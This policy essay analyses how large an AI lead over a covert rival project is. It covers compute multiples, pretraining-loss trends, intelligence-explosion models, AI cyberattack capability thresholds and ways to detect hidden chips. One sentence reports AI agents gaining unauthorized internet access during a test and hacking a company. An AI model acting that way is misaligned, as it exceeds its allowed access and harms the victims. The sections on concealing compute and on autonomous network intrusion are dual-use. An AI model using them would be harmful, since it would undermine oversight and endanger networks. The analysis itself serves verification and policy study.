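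Converting a multiple of effective compute into a lead time assumes that the follower's effective compute grows as fast as the leader's did. A covert project that cannot buy more chips would grow only through better algorithms, so it would take longer to close the same gap.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published data that may show such a change in the speed of progress. Companies first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability p to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, its loss on that token is −log p, and the overall loss is the average over all tokens.

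In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI companies use this loss, also called log-perplexity, to compare models and set shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own record even though it shows competitors where the company stands. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next token a 37 percent probability, and 0.76 means 47 percent.

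*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a paper from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's record of loss for 13 models tested on the same unseen sample of the company's code. The fit leaves out an internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast.

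A speedup like this can greatly shorten a lead stated in months. Closing a gap of 0.05 in loss takes 2.3 years at the old pace and about four months at the new one. If the follower also sped up, a government that measured its lead in 2025 and planned around it would have far less time than it expected.

A slope seven times as steep means about seven times as many doublings of effective compute a year, not a sevenfold rise in g, because over a short stretch loss falls roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute. For example, a company would produce such a break if its effective compute for pretraining went from growing 1.4-fold a year to growing 11-fold a year. The new pace would be close to the ordinary g of 10, so the earlier, slower growth would be the unusual part.

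gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation of this kind. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, gw writes, and Greg Brockman, one of its founders, described the model that it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have used its accumulated chips for several larger training runs in quick succession. On this account, progress will slow again once OpenAI has caught up. gw does not claim to have proved it, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

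Published comparisons suggest that pretraining loss can stall while capabilities improve. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 on this measure, although OpenAI released it almost three years later. Most of the improvement between them came from later stages of training. GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). A covert project could likewise gain on the leader through reinforcement learning while its pretraining loss stayed the same.

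General measures of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that, on Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and asks whether Anthropic simply adopted the same kind of reinforcement learning later. If so, a leader's speedup may widen its lead only until its rival adopts the method too.

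Critics also worry that the record does not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The sample of unseen code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, which the blog Don't Worry About the Vase calls possible but unlikely. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's loss curve, which also falls over time (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). But companies use different tokenizers and data, so subtracting one company's loss from another's does not measure the lead between them.

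### Better models, more copies, more experiments

A project can use a compute advantage to train a better model, to run more copies of the model it has, or to run more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues treat these as separate inputs because a shortage of any one can hold back progress even when the others are plentiful.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that ten times the effective training compute improves a model by about one standard deviation of human ability, the distance from an average test-taker to someone who beats 84 percent of the others. The estimate is based partly on exams where GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5, and it has wide error bars. At g = 10, a six-month lead would be worth half a standard deviation, or the distance from average to the top third. A gap that size could easily matter in hacking,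 but it does not suggest that the leader would be unbeatable.

The number of copies a project can run depends more directly on its chips. With ten times the hardware, the authorized project could run ten times as many copies of the same model and use them to check satellite images or repair software. A more efficient training method does not by itself increase the number of copies. In the example at the start of this section, the leader had 20 times the effective compute but only ten times the chips, so it could run ten times as many copies if both models take the same amount of compute to run.

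Each extra copy also adds less to research, because some copies duplicate each other's work. In the standard economic model that Cunningham and colleagues start from, the pace of discovery is proportional to L^λ, where L is research labor. If λ were 0.5, ten times as many AI researchers would make discoveries only about three times as fast.

The benefit of running more experiments is the most disputed. Anthropic argues that a company with more chips can test more ideas and so finds more algorithmic improvements. If that is right, a leader with ten times the chips would also develop better algorithms, and its lead in effective compute would keep growing. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the export controls that this argument supports.

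Published research suggests that many ideas need very little hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reports that about two-thirds of the recent innovations studied in a 2025 paper by Barnett needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide, and about two-thirds used fewer than 10²² operations in their experiments. At the rate per chip assumed earlier, 16 chips would complete 10²² operations in about 18 days. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also sets limits at 16 H100s and 10²² operations, so its restrictions on chips would prevent only around a third of such innovations.

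That doesn't mean a small hidden project could do two-thirds of a leading company's research. MIRI notes that developers still have to test many innovations in large training runs, and Barnett's figures don't include those runs. Published successes may also leave out earlier failures. A laboratory that tries 50 ideas in small experiments to find one that works needs far more chips, or far more time, than the successful experiment used.

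AI researchers could ease a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments, or worsen it by producing more ideas than the chips can test. Cunningham and colleagues list compute for experiments as a possible bottleneck and ask AI companies to publish how much they spend on it compared with staff, data and running models for research.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithms save proportionally more compute at larger scales, so a single multiple can't show how much a better algorithm helps each developer. Their transformer needed about an eighth of the compute that the LSTM did to reach an easy performance target, and about a 29th to reach a harder one. They extrapolate that at 1.3 × 10²² operations, even an early transformer needed only about a 350th of the LSTM's compute. Most of the other techniques they tested brought small gains that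 did not grow with scale.

By one estimate, all the algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 might add up to only a 20-fold gain in efficiency for training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, compared with 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10²². If so, a covert project with few chips would get less out of the same published methods, and its disadvantage would be larger than the ratio of chips. It would also struggle to discover new methods by itself, because their benefit may be invisible in small experiments. But it could skip that search if the leader published the results.

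This also affects the figure that Scher and colleagues use for the yearly decline in the compute needed to train a model to a given level, which is threefold. If many of the gains behind that trend exist only in larger runs, a result that takes 10²⁴ operations today may take more than four years to become achievable with 10²². However, Gundlach and colleagues experimented on tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and extrapolated their figures for large scales.

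Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks scale has little effect on measured gains when companies measure their progress over short periods. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the gain looks like 3.3-fold. If the company instead tested the new algorithms at the 2025 scale, it might find that the old ones needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match them, a 2.5-fold gain. The difference matters, but it is much smaller than the gap between 20-fold and 3,360-fold that builds up over a decade of growing training runs.

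The choice of baseline can determine whether an analyst measures any algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers with a technique that doubles their efficiency at every scale. Their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers doesn't improve from year to year, but relative to LSTMs it grows by 63 percent a year, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs increases with scale. Two analysts could therefore correctly report different rates of algorithmic progress for the same projects.

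### Diminishing returns and private algorithms

The value of a tenfold lead in compute may depend on how much compute both projects already have. In the transformer experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, each tenfold increase in compute cut the part of the loss that training can remove by about 19 percent (a scaling exponent of 0.093). Each further increase removes 19 percent of a smaller remainder, so a tenfold lead, measured in loss, is worth a little less every year as both projects grow. Ho and colleagues instead assume that each tenfold increase adds the same amount to a model's capability score, so a tenfold lead keeps its value.

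*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) describes two further differences that a single number does not capture. Some computations have to happen one after another, so adding chips cannot always save time. Algorithmic progress may also reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than it creates new ones. A covert project could then reproduce last year's best system on little hardware but still be unable to match this year's. *GATE* still treats effective compute as a useful simplification and notes that major AI companies use it in their planning.

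The biggest problem in measuring a lead over a covert project is that its algorithms are secret, and even an accurate count of its chips would not reveal how efficient those algorithms are. Suppose inspectors correctly estimate that an authorized project has 20 times as many chips as a hidden rival, and assume that both use the same methods. At g = 10, the lead would be almost 16 months. But if the rival has secretly found a method that is seven times as efficient, the real advantage in effective compute is less than threefold and the lead is about five and a half months.

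MIRI discusses one way to reduce this uncertainty. International authorities could run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as they expect a covert project to have, and see how far it gets. The results would include the effects of scale and of scarce experiments, which a formula leaves out. But the shadow project might miss an invention that the real one makes, and it would do the dangerous research that the agreement is meant to stop. MIRI takes no firm position on whether the project is worth the risk.

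## Measuring a lead by thresholds: automated research and cyber capability

A lead in capability thresholds means that the leader's AI can do something the rival's AI cannot. A government might know that its project is five months ahead, or has 20 times a rival's effective compute, without knowing whether it has this kind of lead. If only the leader's AI can break into guarded networks, the leader has a usable advantage even when the rival is just a few weeks behind. A lead of a year may be of little use for that task if both AIs can do it or neither can.

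Two thresholds matter especially for covert projects. The first is AI that does AI research without human help, which could widen a lead. The second is AI that carries out whole cyberattacks, which could help the leader disable a hidden project or help the hidden project do serious harm. No developer is known to have crossed the research threshold, so the evidence on it comes from mathematical models and early company data. Several developers crossed a cyber threshold in 2026, and independent testers recorded when.

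### Milestones toward automated research

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach five milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Do all of an AI project's coding, replacing its whole coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Do all AI research and development, making human researchers obsolete |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Surpass the project's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
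| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Surpass the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

An automated coder lacks the "research taste" of a superhuman AI researcher, which is the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. It can set up experiments very quickly, but people still decide which ones are worth running. Once AI has the taste of the best human researcher, the project no longer needs people to make those decisions. Faster coding then helps less and less because the project runs short of compute for experiments, so further speedups depend on learning more from each experiment. Progress can accelerate through taste alone if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder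 to find.

In some of the model's simulations, AI goes from SAR to superintelligence in months, while in others the intelligence explosion stalls until the project gets more chips. Eli Lifland, one of the developers, put the chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence at 30 percent within a year and 60 percent within three years, compared with 26 and 43 percent from the model alone. He raised the figures partly because AI might also speed up chip production and the wider economy, which would help an authorized project much more than a hidden one. AI 2027, the group's earlier scenario, treated about one year as plausible for roughly the same stretch.

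The dates are even less certain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures Project's model because changing a single parameter can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter describes whether each doubling in the length of tasks that AI can complete is easier than the last.

### How much research AI does today

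The latest figures on automation come from the companies themselves. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

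A system that writes most of a company's code is not an automated coder if the staff still have work that AI can't do. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

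A simple formula shows why the last part of the work matters so much. Suppose AI does a share s of the research instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then runs

1 / (1 − s)

times as fast as before. At 26 percent, the speedup is only 1.35-fold. At 90 percent it is tenfold, and at 99 percent it is 100-fold. A leader at 36 percent whose rival is at 26 percent works about 16 percent faster than the rival. A leader at 99 percent whose rival is at 89 percent works 11 times as fast, although the gap is still ten percentage points.

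The formula exaggerates the speedup because AI work and experiments also take time. If a project spends 20 percent of its time waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten, its research can become at most five times as fast. Training runs are the most obvious such delay. Chan and colleagues note that they can take three months or more, although developers can keep improving a model after its main training run.

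### Models of a software-driven intelligence explosion

In a software-driven intelligence explosion, AI improves the methods for building AI fast enough that progress keeps accelerating without any new chips. Economists' models of this usually begin with the size of the AI workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, each lasting up to eight hours, AI models used about 500,000 tokens per task. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million full-time researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands employed at the leading companies. This assumes that expert-level AI takes no more computing power to run than today's models.

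Such a workforce speeds up research at first, but the speedup fades if ideas become harder to find more quickly than the workforce grows. Chan and colleagues describe this with the equation

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labor. The exponent λ measures how much extra labor helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more labor, so E grows in step with A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is above 1. At exactly 1 the pace stays constant, and below 1 progress gradually slows.

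Ho and Whitfill found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Averaging their estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and calculate that nine doublings would take about 17 months. By then, AI would be progressing more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

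This result depends on uncertain inputs. In two of the three research areas, the 90 percent range for r extends below 1, where there would be no explosion. The estimates also come from years when AI companies were rapidly adding chips, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from hardware. The true r would then be lower than estimated for anyone with a fixed stock of chips, including most covert projects. But most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after pretraining, and including them would raise r.

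*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress that a single measure of software quality combines. Greater efficiency lets a project run more AI researchers on the same chips, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. In the long run, the slower of the two limits how fast research capacity grows. A project that doubles its number of AI researchers every few months would therefore not set off an intelligence explosion if humans still had to do a fixed share of the work.

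### Whether scarce chips would prevent it

The equation used by Chan and colleagues leaves out the compute that experiments require. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the outcome depends on how well research labor can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A project with few chips can make up for the shortage with more research labor if σ is above 1, but not if σ is below 1, because the extra researchers wait for experiments.

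Suppose compute and labor count equally and AI gives a project 100 times as much research labor but no more chips. In the standard formula, if σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, is 2, the project's effective research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it roughly doubles, and even unlimited labor could not more than double it. Whitfill and Wu conclude that with σ below 1, an intelligence explosion could occur only if ideas became easier to find so quickly that a fixed number of human researchers could also cause one.

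Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on σ mixed. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. But researchers can already extrapolate from some very small experiments, and AI might learn to do this better.

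### Whether being one step ahead is enough

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that crossing a threshold first would let anyone dominate a close rival. They argue against states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They divide progress into numbered levels and suggest that capability may rise so continuously that no single level is enough to defeat a rival one level behind. An AI at level 30 might defeat one at level 15 and still have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. People who favor racing seem to assume instead that at some level N, AI can defeat anyone who has reached only level N − 1.

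They also give reasons why a leader may struggle to get 15 levels ahead. If each addition of compute and data brings a smaller gain, catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward. Followers can distill the leader's models, and states can steal them outright. People generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where level five means a company can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

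Theft is a particular problem for a lead measured by thresholds. A rival that steals a trained model gains its abilities as soon as the rival can run it, however long the leader took to develop them. But the rival doesn't gain the leader's chips, so it may be able to run only a few copies.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge the reply that AI research could accelerate itself. If each AI system can design a more efficient successor, a leader that automates research first may soon be many levels ahead. Chan and colleagues likewise think a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace.

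Chan and colleagues' model can show how large the effect might be. Suppose two projects are identical except that one is 4.5 months behind. When the leader automates its research, its software is one doubling ahead. If both then follow the path the model calculates, after 17 months the leader has completed nine doublings and the follower four. The lead has grown from one doubling to five, which makes the leader's software about 30 times as good by this measure.

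But the follower is still 4.5 months behind, like the second car in Kokotajlo's comparison, so the leader has no extra time to use its larger advantage. If the leader eventually reaches physical limits, the follower reaches them 4.5 months later. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so a 4.5-month lead eventually shrinks to less than one doubling.

Automating research first gives the leader more time only if the follower cannot then progress as quickly as the leader did. A covert project with a tenth of the leader's chips could run a tenth as many AI researchers. With λ at 1.40, the equation implies that it would progress about 25 times more slowly than the leader did with equally good software. But a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research, which is hard to believe. At the λ of 0.5 from the earlier example, the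 covert project would be only about three times slower. The time an authorized project gains by automating research first therefore depends heavily on λ, which nobody has measured well.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

In cyber capability, one developer has already crossed a threshold before the others. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

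These challenges test skills one at a time. AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines where an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take full control. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts. That version was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulation of an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

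The simulated networks were easier to attack than most real ones because the model began with network access, nobody was defending them, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended companies, but AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Chan and colleagues describe a real attack in which OpenAI's agents obtained unauthorized internet access during a cyber test and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face.

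AISI was also unsure whether Mythos Preview marked a break in the trend. It measures the length of a hacking task by how long the task takes a human expert, and tracks the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above both trends. But Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, so the tests were too easy to show how far above the trend it was.

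### How long others took to match it

OpenAI matched Mythos Preview within about three weeks. At the end of April, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts (Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026), and it later gave the figure as three. In the same comparison, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent on expert-level challenges and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6 percent (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). By July, OpenAI led on "The Last Ones", with GPT-5.6 Sol outperforming Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

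AISI's explanation for the trend helps account for this speed. The institute thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a competitor with equally good general models would acquire the ability without having to discover a special technique.

How long Chinese developers took depends on what counts as a match:

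| What the rival model did | Model | Time after Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Performed about as well overall | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | About 3 weeks |
| Found software flaws about as well | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | About 2 months |
| Finished "The Last Ones" at least once | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 3 months |
| Matched the newer Mythos 5 on harder networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 6½ months |

The two-month figure is the weakest because it is based on finding vulnerabilities, which is only part of an attack. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, cites tests by the security company Semgrep and reporting by *The Wall Street Journal* to argue that GLM-5.2 had caught up at this task. But GLM-5.2 completed an average of only 11 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", and CAISI rated its overall cyber ability on par with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Mythos Preview had clearly surpassed.

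Kimi K3 finished the simulation once in ten attempts but averaged only 17 steps. CAISI and AISI also gave it 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. It turned none of them into an attack that runs any code the attacker wants, while the best American models did so for 20 on average. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, narrowed that gap. Z.ai reports that it scored 84.5 percent at finding flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8, but 54.4 percent at building working attacks, well below Mythos 5's 78.0 (KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*).

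The clearest match was Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. AISI compared it with Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security, and neither model completed the hardest one. AISI had cautioned in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that the earlier lag did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, had repeated it by October.

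The six-and-a-half-month figure is the most useful for neutralizing a covert project, because it refers to whole attacks on better-protected networks. It is an upper estimate, since K3.1 Pro matched a stronger model than Mythos Preview. Moonshot also announced that it had reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before release (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026)), so the company may have been able to build an equally good attacker sooner. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, suggests in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that China may have very good models it keeps private. But Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview for some time before announcing it, which would make its real lead longer than the gap between the public dates.

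All these rivals were established AI developers, but a covert project could simply have downloaded K3.1 Pro once Moonshot published its weights in November.

Withholding a capability may extend the lead. American officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models to train K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests K3 may have learned mostly from Claude's answers on general knowledge, programming and similar topics, which would explain why its hacking scores were so much weaker. If so, an authorized project could slow its imitators by denying outsiders access to its models' most dangerous skills. This is still a hypothesis, and Moonshot released a model matching Mythos 5 little more than three months after K3.

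### Real thresholds and lines on a smooth curve

Gradual improvement can look like a sudden jump when a task has many steps. If a model has the same chance p of completing each step of a 32-step attack and cannot retry, it finishes the attack with probability p³². At 90 percent reliability per step, it succeeds about 3 percent of the time. At 95 percent it succeeds 19 percent of the time, and at 98 percent more than half the time. Real attacks have easier and harder steps, but the arithmetic shows how small gains in reliability can take a model from almost never finishing "The Last Ones" to finishing it regularly.

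The difference matters to the network's owner, because a half-finished attack may do little damage. But by the same arithmetic, a rival whose model rarely succeeds may need only a slightly better one to succeed often. This and the speed at which OpenAI and Moonshot caught up suggest that capability improves fairly smoothly before and after the first completed cyberattack. The leader can benefit from reaching that threshold first, but only if its agencies are ready to use the new ability within weeks or a few months.

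Some of the AI Futures Project's milestones are defined as cutoffs on a continuous scale. One is reached when an AI researcher's advantage over the best human researcher is twice the gap between the best and median human researchers, but an advantage of 1.9 times that gap would have nearly the same effects.

The superhuman AI researcher is a better candidate for a real discontinuity, because removing the last human task changes the speed of progress. The approach may still be gradual. Anthropic's share of automated work rose continuously from 1 to 26 percent, and research will speed up somewhat before the share reaches 100. If software keeps improving faster and faster after full automation while the stock of chips stays fixed, the leader has crossed a threshold that can turn a one-step lead into a lead of several steps. If the pace levels off because experiments are scarce or ideas run out,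 full automation will have brought a single speedup, and a rival that automates its own research a few months later will get the same one.

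## Finding a covert project

A leader that automates its research first still cannot disable a rival it has not found. A larger AI lead could help a great deal with the search if investigators already hold the evidence but have failed to recognize it, though it helps much less if nobody collected the evidence.

### The AI 2040 agreement

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published AI 2040, a scenario that includes estimates of how much computing power a state could hide. In the scenario, the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries act in their own interest and cheat when it benefits them.

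Because the American and Chinese governments don't trust each other, their agreement has to work even if both try to break it. Under the plan in *Introducing Plan A*, they take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move both into licensed data centers that the other side's auditors can inspect. New chips are easier to control, since only a few companies can design or make them. Most existing chips are in data centers too big to hide, and inspectors trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips this way.

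The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast about the plan, put its initial cost in the single-digit billions and say it would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

### How much compute could stay hidden

A covert project would have to run on chips that inspectors miss. AI 2040 estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the deal, could obtain 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This 80 percent interval assumes that the American government also does its part competently. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100 equivalents then.

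The median estimate is that a covert project starts with about 1.5 million H100e. This doesn't account for the chance that inspectors find it later. The part of the scenario that describes a covert project assumes a stock of about 500,000 H100e.

A researcher at MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring under MIRI's proposed treaty. This range counts all unmonitored AI-relevant chips, whether or not they end up in the same project. It includes chips that owners hide before the agreement starts and gaming chips that someone buys and modifies. The researcher expects the number to fall over time as chips wear out and inspectors find more of them.

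Epoch AI has estimated how many chips have already been smuggled into China. Public allegations of diverted or missing chips add up to almost 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. To estimate the total, Epoch AI had to assume what share of smuggling comes to light. Its median assumption is about 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It checked the result against a separate estimate built from the number of Chinese resellers and their sales.

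Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use ownership records to estimate a rough ceiling on the number of chips that could be hidden. Analysts can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

| Estimate | What it counts | Size |
|---|---|---|
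| AI 2040, median | Chips China could divert before the deal starts | 1.5 million H100e |
| AI 2040, storyline | Stock of one covert project | 500,000 H100e |
| MIRI researcher's guess | All chips that escape monitoring | 10,000 to 500,000 H100e |
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled into China through 2025, for all buyers | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Chips with no known owner | About 1 million chips |

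AI 2040's estimate and the MIRI researcher's are closer as shares of the world's chips than as absolute numbers, where AI 2040's median is three times the top of the researcher's range. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. The MIRI range is 0.05 to 2.3 percent of that stock, which includes AI 2040's whole interval. Much of the difference in absolute numbers comes from AI 2040's assumption that the world will soon have many more chips.

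Epoch AI's median estimate, about 3 percent of the world's compute, makes AI 2040's range believable. It is weaker evidence about what a treaty would miss, because the smugglers only had to evade one country's export controls, while a treaty would add inspections inside China. Epoch AI points out that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. Investigators can therefore learn that thousands of chips have disappeared without knowing which building they are in.

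### What gives a project away

Chip records show more about who owns chips than where they are. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers facilities with only 15 percent of the world's frontier chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips over hunting for secret data centers, because fewer than 20 factories make the chips and a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips. Scher and colleagues also propose that officials pose as buyers and sellers to infiltrate smuggling networks. Records work best against large projects, because if a million chips have no known owner, a project with 1,000 of them hardly changes the total.

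A building gives itself away mainly through its cooling equipment, which becomes more ordinary as the facility shrinks. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

| Facility | Power | Cooling | Where else such equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
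| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

The largest of these would fit into about 2,000 square meters, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. The smallest would fit into a shipping container. One program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every facility above 10 MW in its test and missed all four smaller ones.

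These results are for owners who weren't trying to hide. If owners did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, although the larger one would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100e on the seabed. It would be technically feasible, but the chips need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is very hard underwater. Investigators would have the best chance of finding the site during construction, by watching the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. It would be much harder to find once it was running.

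Electricity use can expose much smaller sites if investigators have good data. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studied clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, each cluster uses about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use far less power at night, so a cluster with its own meter would stand out. Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing power at about 4,000 sites, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts by Parshall's estimate. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

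A more careful operator would put the cluster behind the meter of a business that uses at least five times as much power. Parshall counts about 235,000 such sites in the United States, and inspectors would have to visit some of them at random. If they visit a fraction f of the sites and the project has k clusters, they find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

A training run of 10²⁶ operations over two years would need about 131 clusters. Inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one if they visited 2.3 percent of the candidate sites over those two years, or about 2,650 sites a year. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only about 13 clusters, so the same chance would require about 24,000 visits a year. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

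A small project is hard to find, but splitting a large project into small pieces helps hide it less than one might expect. Although each piece is less conspicuous, investigators have more chances to find one, which may lead them to the others.

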